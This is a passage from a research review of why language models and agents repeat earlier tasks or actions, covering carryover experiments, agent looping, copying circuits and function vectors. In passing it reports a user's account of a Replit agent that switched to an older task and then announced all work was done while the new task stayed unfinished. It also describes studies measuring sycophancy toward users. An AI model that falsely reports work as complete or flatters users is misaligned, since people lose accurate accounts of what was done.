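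Standing preferences can be strong enough to hide any effect of history. In another experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them favoured "leisure" questions, which the researchers had designed to draw out the kind of writing models produce when they can write about anything. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements were unpopular with all 20. The most and least popular types were usually more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess. A 600-point gap means that a model chooses the more popular type about 97% of the time. A model that could either write a reflective essay or recommend a product might therefore choose the essay that often even if it had not just written one.

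The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Given two equally attractive questions, six of the 20 models would choose the one in their favoured position at least 76% of the time. If an experimenter always lists the tasks in the same order, such a model will seem to be repeating its task.

Wang and colleagues argue that what developers train models to do doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since users often want help with tedious work. The preferences might instead come from human writing, where complaints about boring work are common. The researchers had no base models to compare, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from.

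Offering models sequences of tasks is another way to test whether they prefer repetition. In an informal test, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks, such as one task followed by another, as well as between single tasks. Each pair's rating, based on how often the model chose it, correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings. If ratings simply added up, doing a task twice would be rated exactly twice as high as doing it once, with no bonus for repetition or variety.

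But the correlation was far from perfect, and it is weak evidence about repetition. Five of the 12 tasks were harmful requests, such as planning to sabotage nuclear power plants, so much of the correlation could come from the models avoiding any pair that contained one. The models also chose tasks without doing them, so the test measures what they would plan in advance rather than what they do after finishing a task.

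### Free choice after a finished task

No published experiment seems to have run the most direct test of task repetition, which is to have a language model complete an assigned task and then let it choose freely between that task and another.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, do a wide variety of tasks. With the task and their answer still in the input, the models then rated their motivation to do a similar one. These ratings tended to be higher when the models said they had been more motivated during the first task (a correlation of 0.83).

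This correlation doesn't show whether doing a task makes a model more or less inclined to do it again. If every rating fell by 20 points after the task, the correlation would be the same. The models also didn't rate a different task at the same point, so we can't tell whether any change was specific to the task they had just done. Nahum and colleagues did have models choose between two tasks, and the models tended to pick the one they had separately rated as more motivating. But the models made each choice in a fresh session, and the researchers stopped the reply before the model began the task.

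The alchemy game is closer to the missing experiment, because players chose each new potion after trying to brew one. On average, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated their previous choice with a probability of 0.93 and Qwen3 with 0.94, compared with 0.54 for humans.

Claude's repeat rate may have nothing to do with its history. Its favourite potion was the first on the list in all 50 runs, although it brewed its chosen potion correctly only 7% of the time. A player with no memory who picked the first potion 96% of the time would have a repeat rate of about 0.92. GPT-5 did not favour the top of the list, but it brewed its chosen potion correctly 87% of the time, so it may have been repeating what worked. GPT-5.4, which played through a web page as the human players had, repeated its choice with a probability of 0.84 whether or not its attempts succeeded, so its repetition is harder to explain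 in this way.

Molinaro and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 12 to 120 of the game's 188. This made little or no difference to which potions they chose. But even the shortest history included the previous round, so we can't tell from this test whether that round influenced the next choice. A version with no earlier rounds would have provided a baseline.

Asking the models to reason before answering had a larger but inconsistent effect. Qwen3's repeat rate fell from 0.94 to 0.69 and Gemini's from 0.53 to 0.30, while GPT-5's rose to 0.98. The researchers suggest that reasoning helped Gemini find the recipes sooner, which left it more time to rotate through them. A model's repeat rate in this game therefore seems to depend partly on its strategy.

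The first free choice in the game does follow a randomly assigned task, because each player began with 12 practice rounds that assigned each of the six potions twice, in random order. A model with no carryover would choose the last practice potion again one time in six, or in about 8 of 50 runs, even if it favoured a particular potion or list position. The reported repeat rates combine all the free rounds, so they don't show how often models repeated the last practice potion in the first free round. Comparing that rate with one in six would need no new experiment, but with 50 runs per model it would detect only a fairly large effect.

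## Agents that repeat their own actions in long runs

An agent in a long run also chooses what to do next with a record of its earlier choices in its context. Wan and colleagues call its tendency to continue as before *conversational inertia*. They think agents imitate their own earlier replies as if they were worked examples. To test this, they changed how much of the record an agent sees, measured attention, and trained models to resist the tendency.

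### Full, windowed and cleared histories

The tests used three models in eight text games and simulations, including a maze, ALFWorld's household chores, Hangman and TextCraft, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. They compared four ways of handling the agent's history, which is made up of rounds, each consisting of an observation and the agent's reply. With a full history, the agent sees nearly every earlier round. With a window, it sees the last six. With periodic clearing, the history grows towards 12 rounds, is cut to the latest one, and grows again. The fourth method also clears the history but adds a summary of the removed rounds. The table shows average scores across the eight environments.

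| What the agent saw | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Periodically cleared history | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Cleared history with summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

The two small open models scored about ten points lower with the full history than with the window, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 1.4 points lower. All three models scored higher with clearing than with the window, although Llama gained just 0.6 points. A cleared history is about six rounds long on average, the same as the window, so a lower average length can't explain the gain. The gain is rather uneven, with about two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's improvement over the window coming from TextCraft, where its score rose from 55.0 to 81.8.

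Qwen3-8B also scored higher when each clearing left less history. It averaged 68.9 when one round remained, 67.1 with three, 62.1 with six and 60.7 with eleven. But an agent that only ever saw the latest round averaged 62.2, so it needed some history. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had decided that its task was impossible and kept issuing the command "exit" until the clearing removed those rounds from its input.

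Adding summaries made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's average. The summaries described what the agent had been doing, but not in the original words. If knowing about its earlier conduct were enough to make an agent continue it, as local consistency suggests, the summaries should have brought back some of the harm. The average shows no sign of this, though useful information in the summaries could have cancelled it out.

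### Diagonal attention

To look for imitation inside the model, Wan and colleagues measured which earlier tokens it attends to as it writes. They found that the $i$-th token of a reply attends unusually strongly to tokens near the $i$-th place in earlier replies. On a grid with the new reply along one side and an old reply along the other, these strong weights form a diagonal line. If $A_{i,(m,j)}$ is the attention from token $i$ of the new reply to token $j$ of the $m$-th earlier reply, and the new reply has $n$ tokens, the measure is roughly

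$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{m}\ \sum_{|j-i|\le 5} A_{i,(m,j)}.$$

This measure adds up the attention that falls within five places of the matching position. In Qwen3-8B, this diagonal band received about 2% of all attention, out of the 9% that went to earlier replies. As a run went on, attention to earlier replies kept growing, while attention to the user's messages (here, the game's observations) stayed fairly stable. Both kinds of text get longer every round, so length alone doesn't explain the growth.

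This pattern is what we would expect if the model copies, and it fits earlier work on copying circuits. But an agent's replies tend to follow a fixed format, a thought and then an action, so the same position in each reply usually holds the same kind of content. A model that checks its last action to *avoid* repeating it would also have to attend to that position. The 7% drop in diagonal attention when the history is cleared is also weak evidence, because a newly cleared history contains hardly any earlier replies to attend to. Wan and colleagues say they don't claim to have shown that diagonal attention causes poor performance.

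Their comparison of two models also gives reason to doubt that repeating the last action is the main way a long history lowers scores. Qwen3-8B had more diagonal attention than Llama 3.1 8B and repeated its last action more often, in 28.1% of TextCraft steps against 6.0%, so we would expect it to lose more from a long history. But switching from the window to the full history lowered Qwen's TextCraft score by only 3.8 points, compared with 19.1 for Llama. Repeating an action is also sometimes correct, such as when an agent in a maze moves down a corridor.

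### Imitation, errors and distraction

A small maze experiment comes closer to testing imitation directly. The researchers placed a Qwen3-8B agent at a fixed position and gave it one of two prefilled histories of four moves. One led efficiently to that position (left, left, up, up), and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The position, available moves and best route were the same in both cases, but agents did much worse over the next 60 steps after the back-and-forth history. The window didn't help, even though the prefilled moves soon dropped out of it, presumably because the agent had by then filled it with similar moves of its own. After the back-and-forth history, agents with periodic clearing scored 32.8, compared with 3.1 for agents with the window.

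The content of the history therefore changed the agent's behaviour, and an agent can apparently keep a bad pattern going by repeating it. Clearing the history leaves only one round, which is too short to show an alternating pattern. We would expect this result if the agent treats its own moves as worked examples. The result also fits discourse continuation, since a back-and-forth sequence usually continues back and forth, and local consistency, since the moves appeared as the agent's own. It doesn't rule out lexical recency, because the two histories favour different words. Presenting the same four moves as another player's would at least separate local consistency from the other explanations.

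In the main comparison, a shorter history also removes the agent's mistakes and much irrelevant text, either of which could lower scores even without repeated actions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects using a much simpler task. The model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong.

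Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. With length held fixed, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This happened in larger models too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of errors with more errors, which is a form of discourse continuation. The user wanted the additions to continue, so this is persistence in the manner of working rather than in the task. But it means that removing old rounds can help an agent by removing evidence of bad play, even if the agent would never have repeated those particular moves.

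They also found that the planted errors did not affect recent models that reason before answering. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and neither of their other two models is a reasoning model. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how strong conversational inertia is in current agents, which usually reason before they act.

### Training on pairs of actions

If long histories produce more imitation than short ones, a model's own choices can serve as training data against it. At a given point in a run, Wan and colleagues had the model choose one action with the full history in view, $a_{\text{long}}$, and another with only the last six rounds, $a_{\text{short}}$. They discarded pairs in which the two actions were the same and collected 1,000 pairs per environment. Training then taught the model to prefer $a_{\text{short}}$, by minimising

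$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_{\text{short}} \mid c)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{short}} \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_{\text{long}} \mid c)}{\pi_0(a_{\text{long}} \mid c)}\right),$$

where $c$ is the short history, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a small constant. The loss falls when the short-history action becomes more probable, relative to the original model, than the long-history action. The method needs no game scores and no examples from experts.

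Training reduced Qwen3-8B's diagonal attention by 11% with the shorter histories and 14.5% with the full one, more than it reduced attention to earlier replies in general. The average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, even though training never presented the actions with more than the short history. It also rose from 64.9 to 67.4 with the window and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clearing. Llama's averages hardly changed, moving by between −0.4 and +0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors reported for Qwen.

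Qwen may have scored higher at least partly because it was trained on better moves, and not only because it imitated itself less. It played better with six rounds of history than with its full history, so the preferred action in each pair was probably the better move more often than not. Training on better moves should improve play whatever made the other moves worse. The quality of the moves also seems to matter because, when the researchers trained Qwen to prefer actions chosen with one round in view over actions chosen with six, the score with clearing reached only 70.3, although a one-round history leaves the least to imitate. An experimenter could separate the two effects in the maze, where the shortest route to the goal is known, by keeping only pairs in which both moves bring the agent equally close to the goal and seeing whether the training still helps.

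### When the record prevents a repeat

An agent's history can also stop it from repeating itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied loops, defined as an agent repeating a tool call with the same arguments and getting the same result. The main test was CodeGym, where agents solve problems through long sequences of tool calls. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, failed to mark the one it found as visited, and ran the same search twice more.

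With the full history, 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a loop. This rose to 57.3% when the software summarised older material beyond 4,096 tokens, and to 65.3% when it cut that material off. The success rate fell from 31.7% with the full history to 25.1% with summaries and 18.0% with the material cut off.

A controlled test supports the explanation that agents repeat a call because the record of it is missing from their history. The test used 300 points from these runs, each in two versions, one with the latest completed call and its result in the history and one without. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

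Lexical recency alone would make a repeat more likely when the call is recorded, since the record contains the exact words of the call. Any pull towards those words must have been weaker than the effect of the information that the call had already been made. Gumaan found that recording a call did make a repeat more likely, but in much smaller models and with calls that had failed. The 48.8% is best understood as a standing preference. Without the record, the agent is in the same situation as when it first chose the call, and it often makes the same choice.

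The same model, Qwen3-8B, thus did best with its full history in CodeGym and worst with it in the tests on conversational inertia, probably because the current observation contains more of what the agent needs in some tasks than in others. In the maze, each observation gives the agent's position, the goal and the nearby walls, so old rounds add little. In CodeGym, the result of an earlier search may appear only in the history. An agent may therefore repeat actions because it copies its past or because it can no longer see it, and a count of repeated actions can't separate the two cases.

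Lost information does not fully explain these loops. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its input, and summaries with an explicit list of past actions reduced loops little or not at all. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own loops to prefer the agent's next different, non-looping action over each looping action. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%.

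Success barely changed, rising from 25.1% to 25.9%. At this size, the loops seem to have been mostly a symptom of an agent that was stuck for other reasons, even though runs with loops had failed 85% of the time before the training and runs without them 68%. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the same training raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops did cause some of that model's failures.

### An agent that plays Pokémon

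Observations from long runs outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The best known is in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue on a live stream, and it finished the game after 813 hours. Google reports that once its input had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation "anecdotal" and gives no count of repeats and no comparison with a shorter history.

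This looks like conversational inertia on a much larger scale, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a far stronger model than Qwen3-8B. But other things varied along with the length of the history. An agent stuck in a difficult maze produces a long record of similar actions because it is stuck, so that record may be a result of the repetition as well as a cause. Zhang also kept changing the software during this first run.

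The same report describes another kind of fixation that has little to do with copying actions. Gemini spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which the player needs in remakes of the game but which doesn't exist in the original. The software had the agent keep a list of goals, and it replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns. False information could spread through the goals and summaries and take a very long time to undo, a problem the report calls "context poisoning". An agent in this state repeats itself because it is following its own notes, so clearing the old actions would not help as long as the notes remained.

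### Agents without a task

Unlike Gemini, which had a game to win, the agents in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) were told that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Six models ran three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself that opened the next one. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator.

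Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and carried it out. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started with the behaviour of ant colonies, moved on to a new search algorithm inspired by them, and ended up looking for bugs in its own code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, for example by predicting its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature.

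GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all three runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 varied between runs. If the pattern had nothing to do with the model, we would expect fewer than one of the six models to repeat the same pattern in all three runs. Three did, which suggests real differences between models. The settings allowed little randomness in the models' replies, which somewhat exaggerates this stability.

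Agreement between separate runs, however, suggests a standing preference, like the preference for "leisure" questions when models choose what to answer. It can't be carryover, because no run could see another's history. Carryover would have to show up within a run. Agents did tend to stay with one subject for many cycles, but the set-up encouraged this by asking for reflection and a plan at the end of each cycle and passing the result on to the next. Giving GPT-5 the notes from a philosophical run by Opus would show whether the subject depends on the notes, in which case GPT-5 would go on philosophising, or on its own preference, in which case it would start a project.

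### Reports from developers and users

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that open models working as coding agents often get stuck reading files in small pieces, sometimes until time runs out. Some of these runs still produced code that passed every test, so the developers training the agents at first kept them as training examples. Training on them could make the next model much worse, because the long series of nearly identical actions reinforced the habit. The developers now discard any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

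This could plausibly lead to a copycat habit, since the training data itself contains the repetition. Filtering the data may not be enough, because agents that learn from rewards behave similarly. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such agents repeating invalid actions in ALFWorld and WebShop, and reports less repetition after adding a penalty for actions that reveal nothing new. Most of the paper's tests used small models.

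Accounts of agents that return to a whole earlier task are rarer. One comes from a user of Replit's app-building agent, in a forum thread called *Replit Agent Switching to an older task mid task*. The user writes that the agent would switch to an older task halfway through a new one, work on the older one, and then announce that everything was done, with the new task unfinished. This is a single, unverified complaint, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it describes task repetition that happened in ordinary use and caused the user some trouble.

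It is also hard to tell the cause from a post like this. The user suspected the agent's "session plan". If that plan still listed the older task as open, the agent may have been following it. Another user blamed long chats and recommended starting a new one. That might well work, but a new chat removes the old requests, the agent's earlier replies, its mistakes and possibly the plan, all at once. To find out which of them mattered, a developer would have to take the agent's exact input from just before the switch and run it repeatedly, removing one of these parts at a time.

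## Measurements inside the model

Rerunning an agent with parts of its input removed can show which parts cause it to repeat a task, but not how the model processes them. To study the processing, researchers record the model's internal activity or switch off some of its components. They have described two mechanisms that could plausibly produce task repetition. One copies tokens, and the other represents a task independently of its wording.

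A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads read the hidden states of earlier tokens and add information from them to the current token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in how models learn from examples in their input. These attention heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

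The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. At the first "sat", a head in an early layer adds the information that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer attends to "sat" because it came after the first "cat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on" and then the rest of the sentence.

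To find these heads, researchers show a model a series of $N$ random tokens twice in a row, so that only copying can help it predict the second half. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) scores each head by

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. In "fork blue seven fork blue seven", a perfect induction head would direct all its attention from the second "blue" to the first "seven", and would score 1.

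Induction heads are a good candidate explanation for lexical recency because they respond to a repeated token regardless of which task it came from. They could also explain how a reply that opens like an earlier tutorial goes on to repeat it, since each copied token leads the heads to copy the next one.

But some heads copy meanings rather than individual tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified *concept induction heads*, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the word as a unit. They tested these heads and the token-copying heads by switching each type off (*ablation*). In Llama 2 7B, ablating the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying.

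When the researchers ablated 32 token-copying heads and had the model copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. Llama 3 8B, given a Python loop to copy, wrote more compact code that did the same thing. Rewording a history should therefore stop the copying of exact strings, as lexical recency predicts, but a model could still copy the content into new words. So a repeat that survives rewording doesn't prove that the model inferred anything about the text or the user.

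### Function vectors

A *function vector* is a list of numbers that represents a task and that researchers can add to another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) described such vectors, which they called task vectors, and Todd, Li and colleagues described them independently in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that when Todd and colleagues added a vector to an unrelated prompt, the model performed the vector's task.

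Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, built such vectors for 12 base models. Suppose the task is to give opposites. They first recorded each head's average output, $\bar a$, over many prompts with ten examples such as "hot: cold". They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's score is the resulting gain,

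$$S = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output and $y$ is the correct answer. If the probability of "small" as the opposite of "big" rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the head scores 0.20. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In most of the models, adding it to the hidden states recovered most of the accuracy that shuffling had destroyed.

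This mechanism could explain why a model that has written three summaries then chooses to "condense" a text, even though the word "condense" appears nowhere in the history. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether vectors depend on wording, using 12 tasks, eight wordings of each and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A vector taken from prompts like "The opposite of X is" also worked in prompts like "antonym(X) =". In the base Llama model, changing the wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on the tasks with the best results. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for translation from English to Spanish.

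The vectors don't seem to work by promoting particular words. When Nadaf decoded them directly into tokens, even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy yielded incoherent lists. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found something similar in translation, where a vector for translating English into one language also raised the ranking of correct words in other languages.

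Nadaf's test is less demanding than it sounds, because every wording of the prompt named the task. The vector helped the model do what the prompt already asked for, and it worked best where the model did well without it. A vector left over from a summarization task would have to affect the output despite a new request to translate. None of these experiments measured whether a finished task's vector is still active when the next request arrives.

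Function vectors may not be the only internal representation of a task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another set of heads that represent tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and hardly overlap with the function-vector heads. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls the question of which internal activity counts as a task vector "still somewhat controversial".

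### Switching the heads off

If a history of film reviews acts as a set of worked examples, it matters which of the two mechanisms the model uses to learn from them. Earlier ablation studies, including Crosbie and Shutova (2024), *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, attributed this learning to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that these studies had probably also removed some of the other mechanism's heads by accident. The two sets of heads barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other.

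In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads harmed learning from examples about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. Removing a model's induction heads would therefore probably leave most carryover from worked examples in place.

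Literal copying, by contrast, seems to depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they could predict only from earlier parts of the input. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance when their induction heads were ablated, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

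Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, took 100 texts in which Llama 3.1 8B had begun to repeat the same phrase over and over, and ablated (switched off) heads as each loop began. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the looping, but ablating more brought some of it back. Ablating random heads also reduced it somewhat, perhaps because many kinds of disturbance can change what the model writes before the loop is established. Therefore, only the additional reduction from ablating induction heads rather than random ones is evidence about copying.

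In another test, ablating induction heads also broke the model's output. A damaged model may stop repeating itself because it no longer produces sensible text, so an ablation is useful evidence about repetition only if it leaves the model's other abilities intact. Doan and colleagues intervened more selectively, on *repetition neurons*, which are smaller units that become more active during loops. Switching off 250 of them in the middle layers reduced looping and lowered the model's ability to recognise patterns from examples by at most 7 percentage points. Switching off 250 in the last layers also reduced looping, but lowered that ability by 36 to 68 points.

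### One loop with two possible causes

Loops may have more than one cause. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting Pythia-1.4B, a small base model, to write exactly the same repeated sequence. In the first, the model continued the opening of an ordinary sentence and began looping on its own, which happened for 82% of 16,000 openings. In the second, the prompt contained only two copies of the looped sequence.

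Two attention heads favoured the repeated tokens in both conditions, though to different degrees. A third favoured them strongly only after ordinary text, and a fourth only after the two copies. Most heads contributed a little after ordinary text, whereas a few counteracted the loop after the two copies.

The researchers also used random sampling, which let the model produce less probable tokens. When the prompt already contained several repeats, the loops that had begun with two copies stayed almost unchanged, while those that had begun with ordinary text also continued, but often with different words.

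The model was more confident at the start of a loop after ordinary text, at least partly because of the choice of prompts. Those loops consisted of the model's own most probable continuations, while the copied sequence first appeared with nothing before it to make it likely. The choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences between heads as easily. Mahaut and Franzon measured which tokens each head favoured but didn't switch any heads off, so their results suggest separate mechanisms but don't show that either loop needs the heads associated with it.

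If the same holds for whole tasks, finding that a copying circuit caused a model to repeat one tutorial would be little evidence about why it repeated the next. An agent that keeps running the same command and a chatbot that answers an old question again may repeat themselves for different reasons, and the same model may repeat itself for different reasons on two occasions.

### Conversations as two-state chains

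Loops of identical text are a long way from task repetition. Simhi and colleagues come closer with their two-state chains of refusals, sycophancy and wrong answers. These are *Markov chains*, in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. The refusal figures given earlier, which come from a set of mostly harmful requests called SORRY-Bench, form the matrix

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 \\ 0.33 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

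The top row applies after a refusal and the bottom row after an answer. The first column gives the probability of refusing. The *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, is 1.57 here. A trace of 1 would mean that the previous turn made no difference.

The trace minus 1 also shows how quickly the influence fades. The gap of 0.57 between the two rows shrinks to $0.57^2 \approx 0.32$ after two turns and to about 0.06 after five.

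The trace averaged 1.31 across three open models and six test sets. Values were highest for refusal, at about 1.6, and lowest for wrong answers, at about 1.1. But neighbouring questions were similar, and a simple calculation shows how much of the trace their similarity could explain.

Imagine a model with no memory that refuses half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If neighbouring questions belong to the same half 95% of the time, the probability that two successive replies match is

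$$0.95 \times (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) + 0.05 \times (2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) \approx 0.79.$$

Both diagonal entries are about 0.79, so the trace is about 1.58, almost the same as the measured value for refusals. After shuffling, neighbours belong to the same half only 50% of the time, so the trace falls to exactly 1. A model without carryover could therefore produce both results.

One of the paper's additional tests gives better evidence of carryover. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the *same* question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. For that test, the last column of the table shows the sum of the two probabilities of staying.

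| Behaviour and test set | Trace, similar questions together | Trace, shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
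| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

With the question held fixed, the sum is closer to the shuffled result than to the original in five of the six rows. The exception is sycophancy when the user suggests a wrong answer, where the sum hardly differs from the original trace. The similarity of neighbouring questions probably explains most of the original excess for refusals and wrong answers, but less for sycophancy. The rest looks like genuine carryover, and it is no longer clearly strongest for refusal.

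The comparison isn't exact, because the first two columns average three models and the fixed-question test drew on only 200 questions instead of up to 5,000. With so few to choose from, neighbouring questions were probably less alike, which could have weakened real carryover too.

Even in this test, the *preceding* question varies. The turns in which the model refused probably contained more dangerous requests than the turns in which it answered, and the request itself may have made the model cautious. That would still be carryover, but from the user's request rather than the model's response. An experimenter could separate the two effects by holding the preceding question fixed and prefilling either a refusal or an answer.

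### The angle between internal states

The geometric part of the study looks at hidden states. For each model and test set, Simhi and colleagues took the hidden state at the first token of every reply, 85% of the way through the layers. They averaged the states for replies that showed the behaviour ($\mathbf h_+$) and for those that didn't ($\mathbf h_-$), and calculated the angle between the two averages:

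$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf h_+ \cdot \mathbf h_-}{\lVert\mathbf h_+\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf h_-\rVert}.$$

In Llama, the angle was 66.5 degrees for refusals on SORRY-Bench and 11.3 degrees for wrong answers on Natural Questions. Across the 18 combinations of model and test set, the trace and the angle had a rank correlation of 0.78. The researchers call this a "geometric trap", in which a model has difficulty leaving a behaviour because its internal states lie far from the alternative.

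However, the angle hardly depends on the history. When the researchers shuffled the questions, Llama's angle for SORRY-Bench was 69.0 degrees, slightly larger than before, while the average trace for that test set fell from 1.57 to 1.09. Because the angle didn't shrink when persistence nearly disappeared, the angle alone can't explain persistence. It more likely reflects how differently the model represents refusing and answering. We would expect a large angle at the first token, since refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

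The correlation is also weaker evidence than 18 independent points would provide, because the points cluster by behaviour. Refusals score high on both measures, and wrong answers score low on both. Any other property that differs between refusals and wrong answers might correlate with the trace just as well.

When a model changed its behaviour between turns, its hidden state rotated by only 77% of the full angle on average, as if it had kept a trace of the earlier state. With shuffled questions, the average was about 89%. But when neighbouring questions are similar, a change of behaviour is most likely on borderline questions, whose hidden states might lie between the average states for the two behaviours even if the model had seen no earlier turn. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't demonstrate causality.

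### What an intervention can settle

The diagonal attention that Wan and colleagues measured in agents is also correlational evidence. To show that an internal mechanism causes repetition, researchers have to change the mechanism and see whether the repetition changes.

*Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) examines a simpler choice between staying and switching. Five small instruction-tuned models listed as many animals as they could. Like people, they named several from one category, such as sea animals, before moving to another. The researchers translated the models' hidden states into the words each model was likely to produce. A switch became more likely as fewer animals from the current category remained strongly active. Labels for the next category, such as "water", became more active before the switch.

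They then found a direction in the hidden states that was associated with switching in general. Pushing the hidden states one way along this direction made the models switch more often, and pushing them the other way made the models switch less often. This is causal evidence that a model's internal state can influence whether it stays or switches. However, the models were doing a single task throughout, and it made sense to leave a category once they had used up its members.

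None of the studies in this section ablated a copying circuit while a model chose between its previous task and another one. An experimenter could do this with any open model that shows the effect, for example by having it choose between another review and a translation after several film reviews. The model would make this choice intact, then without its token-copying heads, and then without the same number of randomly chosen heads instead. The ablation should spare the function-vector heads, following Yin and Steinhardt, and the model must still be able to do both tasks afterwards.

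If the preference for reviews fell to its level without a history only when the copying heads were removed, the carryover would require copying exact tokens. If removing them left the preference unchanged, that would be evidence against lexical recency, unless other heads had taken over the copying. The experimenter could also subtract the function vector for film reviews from the hidden state just before the choice. A smaller preference would then suggest that a lasting representation of the task contributes to the carryover.

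That second result wouldn't show why the representation has this effect. Discourse continuation, inferred user intent and local consistency all require the model to keep track of the previous task, so removing the representation should weaken carryover under any of them. Ablating the copying heads wouldn't separate these explanations either, because small transformers can carry out inference by copying. To tell them apart, the experimenter still has to change the evidence in the history about the text, the user or the author of the earlier work.

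## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each study so far changed one or two features of a history, and most gave the model no choice of task. The experiment proposed here varies four features independently and then lets the model choose its next task. Nobody has run it, so the results in the examples below are invented.

### Carryover after a random first task

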